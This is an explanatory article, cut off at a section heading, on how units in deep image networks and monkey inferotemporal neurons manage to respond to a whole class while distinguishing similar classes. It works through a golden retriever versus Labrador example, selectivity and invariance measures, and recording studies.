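# How neurons in deep networks come to respond to a whole class and still tell similar classes apart

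## What a neuron's tuning is and what the question asks

A neuron's tuning is which inputs excite it strongly, weakly or not at all. The term comes from neuroscience. In 1959 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel reported that cells in the cat's visual cortex responded best to slits of light at a particular orientation, and physiologists still describe visual neurons by the stimuli that drive them. Artificial neural networks, the programs behind most modern image recognition, are built from simple numerical elements also called neurons, and these have tuning too. Some respond to edges or patches of colour. Others, deep inside a network trained to name objects, respond to roughly one kind of object, such as a breed of dog.

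It is not obvious how a response of that last sort can arise. A neuron useful for recognising golden retrievers should respond to a retriever asleep on a rug and to another swimming at dusk, though the two photographs have little in common. It should respond less to a Labrador asleep on the same rug, though that photograph looks much like the first. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) called this the "selectivity–invariance dilemma" in a review of deep learning. Their example was telling a Samoyed, a white dog that looks like a wolf, from a white wolf.

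### Units, layers and training

A unit (the word used from here on for an artificial neuron) outputs a single number, its activation, for each input. It multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, and adds a constant called the bias. Most units then apply a simple non-linear function to the total. The usual choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative totals with zero:

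activation = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Li, Adeli and colleagues (2026), in the Stanford lecture slides *Image Classification with Linear Classifiers*, work through the sum for an image of four pixels, with brightness 56, 231, 24 and 2. Weights of 0.2, −0.5, 0.1 and 2.0 with a bias of 1.1 give −96.8, which a ReLU would turn into zero. Weights of 1.5, 1.3, 2.1 and 0 with a bias of 3.2 give 437.9, which a ReLU would leave unchanged. The image is the same in both cases, so the difference in response comes entirely from the weights and the bias. The calculation is the same for a real photograph but longer, because a colour image of 800 by 600 pixels consists of 1.44 million whole numbers between 0 and 255.

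The first layer of a network takes pixels as input, and each later layer takes the activations of the layer before it. In a convolutional network, the type that dominated image recognition from about 2012 to 2020, a unit in an early layer receives input from only a small patch of the image. *Image Classification with CNNs* (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a colour image 32 pixels square. A filter five pixels square has 5 × 5 × 3 = 75 weights and a bias. Computing the filter's weighted sum at every position in the image produces a 28 by 28 grid of activations, all made with the same 75 weights. Each grid is called a channel, so six filters produce six channels. "Unit" can therefore mean one channel at one position, or one channel averaged over all its positions.

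The part of the image that can affect a unit is its receptive field. In the first layer of this example, it is five pixels across. In a second layer of the same kind, it is nine, because each unit combines neighbouring patches that overlap. Receptive fields keep growing with depth. First-layer filters often come to match oriented edges and opposing colours, while deeper ones tend to match larger structures such as eyes or letters. Much of the research on tuning uses convolutional networks. Since 2021 a different design, the transformer, has taken over most vision tasks, but transformers also contain units that compute weighted sums.

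A training program sets the weights automatically. It feeds the network a small batch of labelled photographs, computes scores for every class, and measures the error with a loss function, a formula whose value is high when the scores disagree with the labels. It then calculates how the loss would change if each weight increased slightly, and moves each weight a little in the direction that should lower the loss. The program repeats this procedure, called stochastic gradient descent, over many batches until the average loss stops falling. Backpropagation calculates each weight's effect on the loss by working backwards from the scores to the first layer, so the program can also correct weights far from the output.

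A readout unit is a unit in the final layer that the training labels assign to one class, so its activation is the network's score for, say, "golden retriever". *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025), a study of invariance in networks and brains, describes such units as selective for the categories the network has learned, and gives a "cup" neuron as an example. This selectivity follows almost directly from how readout units are defined. Hidden units are those between the pixels and the readout, and no label refers to them. If a hidden unit responds to retrievers, it does so only because that response helped lower the loss computed at the output.

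### The tuning function and four kinds of picture

Wang and Ponce (2022), in *On the Level Sets and Invariance of Neural Tuning Landscapes*, write the tuning of a neuron or unit as a function f from images to non-negative numbers. For any image I, whether a photograph or noise, f(I) is the activation. (Readout scores can be negative, like the −96.8 above, but the same idea applies.) They picture f as a landscape in which each possible image is a location and the activation is the height there. Images that excite the unit equally lie on the same contour. This landscape is different from the loss landscape often described in writing about deep learning, where each location is a possible set of weights and the height is the loss. Training changes the weights, which moves the network across the loss landscape and reshapes the tuning landscapes of its units.

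Anyone with the network's weights can compute f exactly for an artificial unit on any image, without the noise and short sessions that limit recordings from a brain. But there are far too many possible images to test them all. Even for colour images 32 pixels square, the number is 256 to the power 3,072, which has about 7,400 digits. Every statement about a unit's tuning therefore rests on a sample of images and depends a good deal on which images the sample contains.

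Pictures of a golden retriever, a Labrador, a tabby cat and a lorry illustrate the problem. The two dogs are separate classes in ImageNet, the collection of labelled web photographs on which researchers have trained and tested many image networks. The standard benchmark drawn from it has 1,000 classes, and the machine-learning textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) notes that more than 100 of them are dog breeds. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) puts golden retrievers and Labradors in a group of ten "retriever-like" classes. A network trained on the benchmark therefore has to tell a golden retriever from a lorry, which is easy, and also from several dogs of much the same build.

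Here are three imaginary hidden units, with invented activations.

| Unit responds to | Retriever on a lawn | Retriever swimming at dusk | Labrador on the same lawn | Tabby cat | Lorry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | 8 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| One particular photograph | 9 | 0 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Retrievers | 8 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The fur unit responds to the whole class, but also to similar classes. The unit matched to one photograph misses most retrievers and still responds to a Labrador standing in the right place. Only the unit in the last row responds to the whole class and excludes similar ones. All three units would look equally good if we compared only the first retriever with the lorry.

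### Why resemblance between pictures is not enough

The retriever unit needs more than a simple measure of how closely a picture resembles known pictures of retrievers. The simplest such measure subtracts one image from the other, pixel by pixel, and adds up the sizes of the differences. In a strip of four pixels, a pale retriever on the left of a dark room might give 200, 200, 30, 30, and the same dog on the right 30, 30, 200, 200. The distance between the two is 680. A slightly darker Labrador on the left gives 190, 190, 30, 30, at a distance of 20 from the first retriever picture. By this measure, the Labrador picture is 34 times closer to the first retriever picture than the second picture of the same retriever is.

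Giving all four pixels the same weight separates the two dogs only if the lighting stays constant. The retriever's total is 460 wherever it lies and the Labrador's is 440, but dimming the lamp by a tenth lowers the retriever's total to 414, below the Labrador's 440. LeCun and colleagues argue more generally that a classifier that thresholds one weighted sum of raw pixels could not possibly separate a Samoyed from a wolf that looks like it and also group together two Samoyeds in different poses.

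Much the same is true of real photographs. Li and colleagues teach their students that all the pixels change when the camera moves. They also show a portrait beside three altered copies, one with parts covered, one shifted by a single pixel and one tinted. All three are at the same pixel distance from the original, though a person would hardly notice the shift. Course notes hosted by Seoul National University describe a program that gives each test image the label of the nearest training image. In ten examples, the nearest image had the right class about three times. The program matched a horse's head to a red car, probably because both pictures had a strong black background. Ten examples are too few to measure how common such mistakes are, but they illustrate the problem. Background and lighting fill many pixels, so they can outweigh the features that separate two breeds, which may fill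 only a few.

Dog breeds are hard to tell apart, even compared with other kinds of objects. *Fine-grained Categorization* (2013), a short account of one team's entry for the dog-breed task in the 2012 ImageNet contest, describes the same two difficulties: differences between breeds can be small, and differences within a breed can be very large. In the landscape picture, the retriever unit needs high ground at places far apart on the map, and the ground must drop steeply wherever a Labrador is next to one of those places.

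### The question in four parts

"How do neurons manage this?" runs together several questions whose answers can come apart:

1. What tuning function would give high activations to retrievers in general and lower ones to Labradors?
2. What arrangement of weights and layers could compute such a function?
3. How does gradient descent reach those weights, given only images and labels?
4. Does any single unit have this tuning, or does the distinction exist only in the joint activity of many units?

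This division has a precedent in the work of the neuroscientist David Marr, who distinguished what a system computes, the representation and steps it uses, and the physical parts that carry out those steps. More recently, He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) urged people who study artificial networks to adopt Marr's scheme and state which level each claim belongs to. Learning needs a separate question because a proof that some set of weights would work is not evidence that training finds it.

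The choice between single units and populations is the easiest part of the question to overlook. Suppose one unit responds to retrievers facing left and another to retrievers facing right. Neither responds to the whole class, but a later unit that adds their outputs will respond to both views. *Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds* (2017) describes sensory systems as having object representations that are not entirely invariant but that a downstream system can still decode in an invariant way. Neuroscientists have long disputed how often single neurons carry content that can be named, and there is a similar dispute about artificial networks. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) described monkey visual neurons in ordinary language and found that such descriptions fit most of the neurons studied. The paper treats this as evidence in favour of single neurons, but says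 that it does not resolve the debate.

### What correct classification leaves open

Labeling retrievers and Labradors correctly doesn't guarantee that a network has units tuned to the difference, even among its readout units, and it constrains hidden units even less. The network's answer depends only on which readout unit scores highest. For a Samoyed photograph in the review by LeCun and colleagues, the network's scores were 16 for Samoyed, 5.7 for papillon, 2.7 for Pomeranian and 0.4 for white wolf. The answer would have been the same with a Samoyed score of 6. In a hypothetical network, the retriever unit might give 5 to a dim photograph of a retriever while the Labrador unit gives 4. For a bright photograph of a Labrador, the retriever unit might give 14 and the Labrador unit 15. Both answers would be right, even though the retriever unit responded almost three times as strongly to the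 Labrador as to the retriever.

A system can also score well because a test is easier than its designers intended. *Why is Real-World Visual Object Recognition Hard?* (Pinto, Cox and DiCarlo, 2008) tested a simple model of V1, the first visual area of the cortex. Neuroscientists would expect such a model to recognise objects poorly, but it beat the leading recognition systems of the day on a standard test of natural images. Those systems are now obsolete, but the same problem applies to any benchmark with too little variation in pose, position and background. *Limits to visual representational correspondence*, a 2021 comparison of 14 convolutional networks with the human brain, raises a related doubt about more modern systems. It reports that object representations become more invariant from lower to higher visual areas in people, but less invariant from lower to higher layers in the networks.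 It suggests that the networks may use brute force to group every instance they have encountered under its label. This is a conjecture, but a network that worked this way could still classify well.

Two networks can give the same output for every possible input and still have quite different tuning inside, so even complete knowledge of a network's behaviour would not reveal its tuning. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, using tiny networks that take a pixel's coordinates as input and output its colour, so that running one over every coordinate draws a single picture. Because the possible inputs are just the grid of positions, the researchers could display the complete response of every hidden unit as an image. One network came from Picbreeder, an open-ended evolutionary search, and drew a skull. The researchers then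 trained other networks by ordinary gradient descent to draw the same skull. The outputs matched, but the hidden units differed dramatically. The evolved network had largely separate units for separate regularities of the picture, while the trained ones split single regularities into pieces and mixed the pieces together. Each of these networks draws only one image, so the comparison is limited evidence about what a large image classifier contains.

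This matters to interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's outputs from its internal structure. One hope for the field, according to He and colleagues, is to predict how a network will behave across a wide range of situations. Calling a unit a "golden retriever detector" makes a small prediction of this kind, that the unit will respond to golden retrievers of every sort and not respond much to anything else, including Labradors. Common ways of labelling units test only part of this prediction. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026), the researchers ran 50,000 images through vision networks, took the 20 that most strongly activated each sampled unit, and had a language model, GPT-5.4, judge whether one visual feature explained them all. This is a reasonable test of whether a unit's strongest responses have a common theme, which is what the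 study set out to measure. But 20 images are only 0.04 per cent of the set. A unit could pass with 20 golden retriever portraits and still not respond to any golden retriever photographed from behind, and the image that activates it next most strongly could be a Labrador.

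## Invariance and selectivity defined, measured and weighed against each other

Researchers call the two halves of the retriever problem invariance and selectivity. They have several formulas for each and don't always use the words to mean the same thing. Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues (2022) point out in *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* that the meaning of "invariant" depends strongly on context.

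### Invariance to a named change

The narrowest definition concerns one stated change to the image. Let t be the change, say a shift of ten pixels to the right, and t(x) the shifted version of image x. According to Quiroga, Torrents-Barrena and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks*, a function f is invariant to t if

f(t(x)) = f(x) for every image x.

A unit is invariant to a set of changes if, for every image, it gives the same value to all the altered versions of that image. If a unit gives 8 to a retriever on the left of a room and 8 to the same dog on the right, that is some evidence of invariance to shifts, but it is far from proof because it covers only two pictures. Real units seldom meet the condition exactly. A unit whose response changes only a little is usually called tolerant, and the person measuring decides how much change to allow.

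A function f is equivariant to a transformation t if applying t to the input changes the output only in a predictable way: f(t(x)) = t′(f(x)), where t′ is a fixed rule that acts on the activations. Invariance is the special case in which t′ leaves the activations unchanged. Convolutional channels are the standard example of equivariance. If a photograph shifts by ten pixels, the channel's grid of activations shifts too (ignoring the borders), because the network applies the same weights at every position. A unit at one position in the grid is therefore not invariant to the shift, but the average over the whole grid very nearly is. The rule t′ need not resemble t. In an illustration by Quiroga and colleagues, rotating the input slides the activations sideways.

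No combination of shifts, rotations and changes of lighting turns one golden retriever into another, so a definition based on such transformations doesn't quite cover invariance across a class. For that, we have to define invariance by the response alone. A unit is invariant across a set of images if they all give it the same activation. In the landscape picture, these images all lie on one contour, or level set. This general definition is hard to use because every unit has level sets. Every unit is therefore invariant to something, possibly to changes that turn one object into another, and we still have to find out what those changes are.

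### Same response for the same thing, and only for the same thing

Anselmi, Rosasco and Poggio (2015), in *On Invariance and Selectivity in Representation Learning*, put the two requirements side by side. They take a set of transformations and call two images equivalent, written I ~ I′, if one of the transformations turns I into I′. A representation μ is a rule that assigns numbers to each image. It is

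- invariant if I ~ I′ implies μ(I) = μ(I′);
- selective if μ(I) = μ(I′) implies I ~ I′.

A representation with both properties gives two images the same numbers if, and only if, one is a transformed copy of the other.

The second condition, selectivity, rules out a trivial solution. A unit that outputs 5 for every image is invariant to every transformation, but useless because it cannot tell any images apart. A plain copy of the pixels has the opposite problem. It is selective, since different images always give different numbers, but it does not make two views of the same dog any more similar.

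The practical benefit of invariance is that a program needs fewer training examples. Anselmi and colleagues consider an object that fits inside a window k pixels wide and may lie anywhere in an image p pixels wide, on a plain background. A program that learns a weighted sum of the raw pixels needs about (p/k)² times as many examples as one that receives the object already centred. If the object is 50 pixels across and the image is 200, it needs about sixteen times as many.

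Both conditions must be loosened to fit a class such as a dog breed. Strict selectivity requires different values for any two images that are not transformed copies of each other. A retriever unit doesn't have to meet this requirement. It can output zero for both cats and lorries, as long as retrievers fall in one range of activations and everything else, especially Labradors, falls outside it. Exact invariance is also too strict for some changes. For smooth deformations of an image, Anselmi and colleagues suggest that stability under small changes is a more natural requirement. A long enough series of slight warps will turn a retriever's head into a Labrador's, so a unit whose response stayed exactly the same at every step would give both heads the same activation.

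### Putting numbers on a unit

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, adapted a score from neuroscience to measure how far a unit's response singles out one class. The class selectivity index is

(μmax − μrest) / (μmax + μrest),

where μmax is the unit's mean activation for the class that excites it most and μrest is its mean activation over all the other classes. For a convolutional channel they first average over positions. The index is 0 if every class gives the same mean and 1 if the unit is active for a single class. (This range assumes that activations are never negative, which holds after a ReLU but not for readout scores.)

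Here are two imaginary units with their mean activations for four classes.

| Unit | Golden retriever | Labrador | Tabby cat | Lorry | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.46 |
| B | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.46 |

In both rows the last three classes average about 0.37, so the index is (1.0 − 0.37)/(1.0 + 0.37), or 0.46. Unit A responds to dogs. Unit B responds similarly to cats and lorries but very differently to the two breeds. B would therefore be better for sorting retrievers from Labradors, even though both units have the same index.

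More classes make the problem worse. Suppose a unit responds at 1.0 to golden retrievers and Labradors, and at 0 to the other 998 classes in the ImageNet benchmark. Its mean response to all classes except golden retrievers is about 0.001, so its index is 0.998, which is nearly perfect even though the unit cannot tell the two breeds apart.

The index also ignores spread within a class, because it is calculated only from class means. A mean of 1.0 could come from an activation of 1.0 for every retriever photograph, or from 10 for one photograph in ten and zero for the rest. Morcos and colleagues mention a different weakness, that a unit carrying a little information about every class would score low. They therefore repeated their analyses with mutual information, which does reflect that information, and got similar results. The index is reasonable for their purpose, which was to find out whether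 a network depends on its class-selective units.

The class score remains in use. In *Localizing Memorization in SSL Vision Encoders*, Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues (2024) built a companion score by replacing the best class with the single best training image, with responses averaged over slightly altered copies of it. Computing both scores for a unit helps tell whether it responds to retrievers in general or to one photograph, since a unit matched to one photograph would score high for that image and low for its class. They compared two networks of the same design on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. In the network trained with labels, the class score rose considerably in the deeper layers. In the network trained without labels, the single-image score was on average higher than the class score in every layer.

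For two named classes a better measure is available, which psychologists and neuroscientists call d-prime:

d′ = (μ₁ − μ₂) / σ

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the unit's mean activations for the two classes, and σ is the average of the two classes' standard deviations. If the standard deviation is 0.3 within each breed, d′ between retrievers and Labradors is 0.9/0.3 = 3 for unit B and 0.1/0.3 = 0.33 for unit A. If the activations are also normally distributed within each breed, a threshold halfway between the means sorts about 93 per cent of the dogs correctly with B and 57 per cent with A, compared with 50 per cent by guessing.

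d′ reflects both selectivity and invariance. A weaker response to Labradors raises the numerator, and more uniform responses to different retrievers lower σ. d′ can be high even when the means are close together. If A's activations scattered by only 0.02 within each breed, its d′ would be 5 and it would separate the dogs very well. However, d′ applies to only one pair of classes at a time. A thousand classes make 499,500 pairs, so someone has to decide which ones matter.

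### An early test on deep networks

Goodfellow, Le and colleagues (2009), in *Measuring Invariances in Deep Networks*, were the first to score the invariance of a network's internal activations and not only of its final output. Their procedure borrows the idea of a neuron firing:

1. Set a threshold for each unit so that it "fires" (exceeds the threshold) for one per cent of random inputs. This share is the global firing rate, G.
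2. Find inputs that excite the unit almost as much as possible.
3. Alter those inputs slightly and record the share of altered versions for which the unit still fires. This is the local firing rate, L.
4. Divide: the invariance score is L/G.

With G at 0.01, the highest possible score is 100. A unit that fired for everything would have L = 1 and G = 1, so dividing L by G would give it a score of only 1.

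The researchers altered synthetic gratings, which are striped patterns, by varying their position or angle. They also used natural video at sixty frames a second, where the altered versions of an image patch were the same patch up to five frames earlier or later. They tested autoencoders, networks that learn without labels to reproduce their own input. A single-layer autoencoder with no constraints on its weights or activity scored 25.88 and the best constrained one 32.41, so on average a unit kept firing for roughly a quarter to a third of the altered patches. Adding layers raised the scores only modestly. The convolutional deep belief network gained much more with depth, but its designers had built in invariance to small shifts.

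Quiroga and colleagues object that nothing justifies the one per cent threshold, and that counting firings has limited value for modern networks, whose units output graded numbers. Goodfellow and colleagues also averaged over only the top-scoring units of a layer, with no method for choosing how many. The retriever problem raises two further difficulties. Five frames last a twelfth of a second, so the score covers only small changes to the images that activate a unit most, and doesn't measure its response to a different dog in a different place. And Labradors are so rare among random inputs that a unit could fire for every one of them and barely lower its score.

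Quiroga and colleagues base their own measures on the variance of a unit's activations, without applying a threshold. They record the activations in a table with a row for each image and a column for each transformed version. In their convolutional networks, the pattern of internal invariance hardly varied with the random initial weights but changed with the dataset and the transformation. A measurement of invariance to rotation on one set of images should therefore not be treated as a general property of the network.

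### Why selectivity might cost tolerance

Many people's first thought is that the two demands must conflict. Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

1. A unit becomes selective by responding only when several features occur together, such as a long golden coat, hanging ears and a broad muzzle.
2. Each extra feature, and each narrowing of the range a feature may take, excludes more images.
3. Turning the dog, dimming the light or moving the camera disturbs those features.
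4. The more features the response depends on, and the narrower their ranges, the more a given disturbance lowers it.
5. So the units that respond to the fewest objects should lose the most response when one of those objects changes in appearance.

Zoccolan, Kouh and colleagues (2007), in *Trade-Off between Object Selectivity and Tolerance in Monkey Inferotemporal Cortex*, turned this into a small model. A model neuron receives n inputs x₁ to xₙ, each with a preferred value c, and responds most when all of them match:

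f(x) = exp(−[(x₁ − c₁)² + … + (xₙ − cₙ)²] / 2σ²)

In this formula σ is the width of the tuning, the distance an input can move before the response drops substantially. If every input moves away from its preferred value by σ, the response falls to 0.61 of its maximum with one input, 0.37 with two, and less than 0.01 with ten. Adding inputs also makes the neuron more selective. If each input lies in the effective range a fifth of the time, independently of the others, one pattern in five excites a neuron with one input, one in 25 a neuron with two, and about one in ten million a neuron with ten. Shrinking σ while n stays fixed produces the same trade-off.

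Selectivity and tolerance could also increase together. If some combination of features is peculiar to one object and survives most changes in viewing, a neuron that responds to it would be both selective and tolerant. Goodfellow and colleagues cite neurons in the human medial temporal lobe that responded to pictures of the actress Halle Berry from different angles and also to her written name. They add that nobody knows what else might have excited those cells. Even so, such neurons make it hard to believe that selectivity always reduces tolerance. How the two are related in ordinary visual neurons has to be measured.

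### What recordings from monkeys found

The measurements come mostly from inferotemporal cortex (IT), the last stage of the pathway that primates use to recognise objects. Zoccolan and colleagues recorded from 94 IT neurons in two monkeys. They tested each neuron on the same 213 greyscale pictures, showing each picture for a tenth of a second. They then took one object that excited the neuron strongly and changed its position, size or contrast, or placed another object beside it.

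They measured selectivity by sparseness, a number from 0 for equal responses to every picture to 1 for a response to a single picture. For responses R₁ to Rₙ,

S = [1 − (mean of R)² / (mean of R²)] / (1 − 1/n).

Sparseness ranged from 0.05 to 0.94. All four kinds of tolerance decreased as sparseness increased, with correlations between −0.3 and −0.46. Neurons in the least selective third of the range had receptive fields more than twice as wide as those in the most selective third. A second object nearby had almost no effect on weakly selective neurons, but it reduced the responses of highly selective neurons to about the average of their responses to each object alone.

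The correlation of −0.46 is good evidence of a trade-off across the population, but sparseness predicts a single neuron's tolerance poorly, since it accounts for only about a fifth of the variation. Part of the rest may be measurement error, because the researchers could show only a few altered versions of each object in a session.

Sparseness also does not measure how well a unit tells similar classes apart, as the retriever problem requires. Applied to the class means of the two imaginary units, the formula gives 0.53 for A and 0.36 for B, so A scores as more selective even though it responds almost equally to both breeds. Zoccolan and colleagues partly filled this gap by testing 49 of their neurons on series of similar shapes, such as one car changing by steps into another. Neurons with sharper tuning along these series were again less tolerant.

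#### Keeping the rate or keeping the ranking

A neuron has high absolute tolerance if its response to an object stays steady as the object changes. High relative tolerance requires only that the neuron keep responding more to that object than to others. Suppose a neuron fires 40 times a second to a large face and 10 times to a large jeep, but 8 times to a small face and 2 to a small jeep. Its absolute tolerance is low because its firing rate depends heavily on size, but its relative tolerance is high because it responds more to the face than to the jeep at both sizes.

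Zoccolan and colleagues concentrated on absolute tolerance, but they also compared each neuron's responses to an effective and an ineffective object, using d′ with the scatter measured over repeated presentations. Among highly selective neurons, the ineffective object drew the stronger response in 15 per cent of comparisons across positions, 23 per cent across contrasts and none across sizes. These reversals were small, with an average d′ of about −0.6, against 3.97 in the reference position. They seem to have occurred mostly where the neuron hardly responded to either object.

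Zhivago and Arun (2016), in *Selective IT neurons are selective along many dimensions*, measured both kinds of tolerance in 99 IT neurons from two monkeys. They used eight white silhouettes, among them a camel, a face and a jeep, and varied the size, position and orientation of each. They also made series of intermediate shapes, for instance between one silhouette and another. Their results were:

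| Change | Correlation of sparseness with absolute tolerance | Correlation of sparseness with relative tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Size | −0.81 | +0.55 |
| Position | −0.77 | +0.39 |
| Orientation | −0.85 | +0.33 |

The more selective neurons changed their firing rates more but preserved their ranking of shapes better. Zhivago and Arun conclude that each neuron has a characteristic sharpness of tuning that applies to every kind of change, including size and position, and that "trade-off" is the wrong description. Neurons sharply tuned for one series of shapes were also sharply tuned for the others (a correlation of 0.70 between two of the series), and in 28 neurons, those more sharply tuned for shape were also more sharply tuned for texture.

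Both columns probably overstate the effect. The absolute measure compares a neuron's highest and lowest rates across sizes and averages over all eight shapes, including those to which it barely responds. For these shapes, a change from 1 to 3 spikes a second counts as a large loss of tolerance, and sparse neurons have more such shapes. Subtracting the neuron's spontaneous activity reduced the correlation for size from −0.81 to −0.46, about as strong as the strongest correlation Zoccolan and colleagues found using only effective objects. The positive correlations also shrank, to between 0.23 and 0.31, when Zhivago and Arun allowed for the less reliable rankings of broadly tuned neurons, but they remained statistically significant. Selective IT neurons seem to vary more in rate and to keep their preferences at least as well as other neurons do.

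#### Both can rise together from one area to the next

DiCarlo and Rust (2012), in *Balanced Increases in Selectivity and Tolerance Produce Constant Sparseness*, compared IT with V4, an earlier area that sends it input. IT neurons were more selective for conjunctions of features, meaning their responses depended more on features occurring in the right combination. They were also more tolerant of changes in position and size. Yet sparseness was nearly the same in both areas. The average neuron in each responded to about 10 per cent of natural images at more than half its highest observed rate.

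Suppose a neuron responds to 10 per cent of images. Requiring an extra feature cuts that share to a third of its former value, but greater tolerance lets the same combination of features appear in three times as many positions and sizes. The share stays at 10 per cent, though the neuron is now both more selective and more tolerant. DiCarlo and Rust still found that sparser neurons within each area were less tolerant, in agreement with Zoccolan and colleagues. The trade-off thus appears among neurons at the same stage of processing but not between stages. In an earlier study, Rust and DiCarlo (2010) traced the gain in tolerance to two changes in single neurons: their responses varied less when an object moved or changed size, and their ranking of objects by response strength was better preserved within the receptive field.

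Sparseness also seems to stay constant further down the pathway. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* (2026) reviews evidence that sparseness does not increase from the first visual area, V1, to V4. The popular picture that neurons respond to fewer images at each stage is therefore misleading.

#### Some invariances are harder than others

So far, "tolerance" has covered very different kinds of change, which are hard to compare. Neurons may cope better with a small shift than with a large rotation just because the shift alters the image less. Ratan Murty and Arun (2017), in *A Balanced Comparison of Object Invariances in Monkey IT Neurons*, dealt with this by equating the total change in pixel brightness. They turned each of ten objects in depth by 30 or 75 degrees, measured the pixel change, and then chose a shift, a change of size and a rotation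 in the picture plane that altered the image by the same amount. On average, a 75-degree turn altered the image as much as shrinking the object to 0.71 of its size, moving it by 2.7 degrees of visual angle or rotating it by about 40 degrees in the picture plane.

The researchers recorded 127 IT neurons in two monkeys. Single neurons kept their ranking of the objects about equally well across the smaller changes in size, position, rotation and view. For the larger changes, close to half the neurons kept a significant part of their ranking across size and position, but only 28 per cent did across rotation and view. The researchers also trained a linear classifier, a program that takes weighted sums of the neurons' responses, to name the objects in their original form, and then tested it on the altered versions. Its accuracy peaked 100 milliseconds after the image appeared for changes in size,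 120 milliseconds for position, and later for rotation and view.

The order in which the invariances peaked is less certain than their order of strength. Invariance to view peaked later than invariance to size in 96 per cent of random resamplings of the neurons, but invariance to rotation peaked later than invariance to position in only 78 per cent, and the delays in single neurons were not statistically significant. The same order of strength appeared in VGG-16, a convolutional network trained to classify photographs. In one of its deep layers, units kept their ranking of objects better across changes in size and position than across changes in rotation and view. This pattern did not appear in an early layer of the network, in a model of V1 or in the raw pixels.

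The classifier was less accurate when the objects were similar. With the larger size change, it named 82 per cent of images correctly when the choices were a shoe, a car, an animal and a motorbike, and 52 per cent when they were a camel, a cow, a deer and a dog. With the larger change of view, the figures were 43 and 32 per cent. Telling similar animals apart across different poses is close to the retriever problem, and IT neurons did poorly at it. However, neurons with strong invariance to one change tended to have it for the others too.

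### Forced along one dimension, avoidable along many

The argument for a trade-off between invariance and selectivity holds if images vary in only one way. Suppose a unit's response depends only on an image's overall brightness and has a single peak. The unit then responds above any given threshold to one continuous range of brightness. If one golden retriever picture has brightness 2 and another has 5, any range that contains both also contains a Labrador picture at 3. Narrowing the range enough to exclude the Labrador would also exclude at least one of the golden retrievers.

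A unit can avoid this trade-off when there are two measurements. If one is the dog's position in the picture and the other is the waviness of its coat, a unit can respond strongly to wavy coats and weakly to smooth ones, regardless of position. Its tuning landscape is then a ridge, level along the position axis and steep along the coat axis. Making the ridge narrower increases selectivity for coat without reducing tolerance of position.

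The weak step in the argument is therefore the claim that a change in appearance disturbs the features the response depends on. In the model of Zoccolan and colleagues, every input had an equal chance of being disturbed, so each added input made the response more likely to be disturbed. If shifting the dog disturbs only inputs that the unit ignores, the response stays at its maximum however many other inputs the unit requires.

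If a unit computes a weighted sum of pixel values, with weights w, a change d in the image alters the sum by w·d. This is each weight times the change in its pixel, added up. The unit is invariant to d if w·d = 0 and sensitive to a breed difference s if w·s ≠ 0. Some choice of weights gives the unit both properties exactly when s is not a linear combination of the changes it must ignore.

The four-pixel strip of a dog in a dark room shows both outcomes. Equal weights cancelled the dog's move and still separated the breeds, until the lamp dimmed. No other weights on these four pixels do better. To cancel the move, the two left-hand weights must have the same total as the two right-hand ones. To cancel the dimming as well, that total must be zero, but then the breed difference also vanishes, because some combination of moving and dimming changes the four pixels exactly as a change of breed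 does. If a fifth input registers the waviness of the coat and stays constant under both changes, a weight on that input alone separates the breeds despite the move and the dimming.

No single pixel in a photograph measures how wavy a dog's coat is. The network must compute that input from the whole image, and the result must stay stable when the dog moves or the light changes. However good the inputs are, invariance and selectivity still sometimes conflict. A golden retriever with its coat clipped short is more like a Labrador, and a unit that ignores coat length in order to respond to the clipped dog loses one of the cues that separate the breeds.

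The recordings fit this picture reasonably well. Neurons in IT have more of both properties than neurons in V4, so the brain evidently uses some of the room that many dimensions offer. Individual IT neurons do not seem to use all of it. Zhivago and Arun found that neurons sharply tuned for shape were usually sharply tuned for size too, although with full use of that room they could be sharply tuned for shape and flat for size. A response that multiplies one factor for shape by another for size would behave this way. Its strength would change with size, but the shapes would keep the same order from strongest response to weakest.

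### The slope separates better than the peak

A neuron with a bell-shaped tuning curve distinguishes similar stimuli better on the sides of the curve than near its peak, where it responds most strongly. This is because the sides are steep, so a small change in the stimulus changes the response much more there than near the peak, where the curve is almost flat.

The one-input curve f(x) = exp(−x²/2σ²) peaks at x = 0. Suppose two stimuli differ by 0.2σ. If they lie at equal distances on either side of the peak, the responses are identical. If one lies at the peak, the responses are 1.00 and 0.98. If they lie at 0.9σ and 1.1σ, the responses are 0.67 and 0.55, a difference six times as large, because the curve is steepest at a distance of σ from the peak.

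Studies of tuning often express this sensitivity to small changes as Fisher information (Kriegeskorte and Wei, 2021, *Neural tuning and representational geometry*). When the noise in the response is the same everywhere, Fisher information is the square of the slope divided by the variance of the noise. The d′ between two nearby stimuli is then roughly the slope times the distance between them, divided by the standard deviation of the noise. Fisher information is zero at the peak, where the slope is zero. Many biological neurons are noisier when they fire faster. If the variance grows in proportion to the rate, the point of highest Fisher information moves a little further down the side, to about 1.4σ from the peak.

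Long training may shift neurons toward monotonic tuning, in which the response keeps rising, or keeps falling, from one end of a range of shapes to the other. Such a response has no flat top in the middle of the range, where neighbouring shapes would get nearly equal responses. Suzuki and Tanaka (2011), in *Development of monotonic neuronal tuning in the monkey inferotemporal cortex*, trained monkeys extensively to discriminate among similar artificial objects and compared inferotemporal neurons across different training histories. They report that monotonic tuning developed with the training.

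The response of a golden retriever unit should therefore change most steeply between golden retrievers and Labradors. If the response keeps rising with the length and waviness of the coat, the image that activates the unit most could show an exaggerated dog that differs more from a Labrador than any real golden retriever does.

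## How layers can combine features to get both

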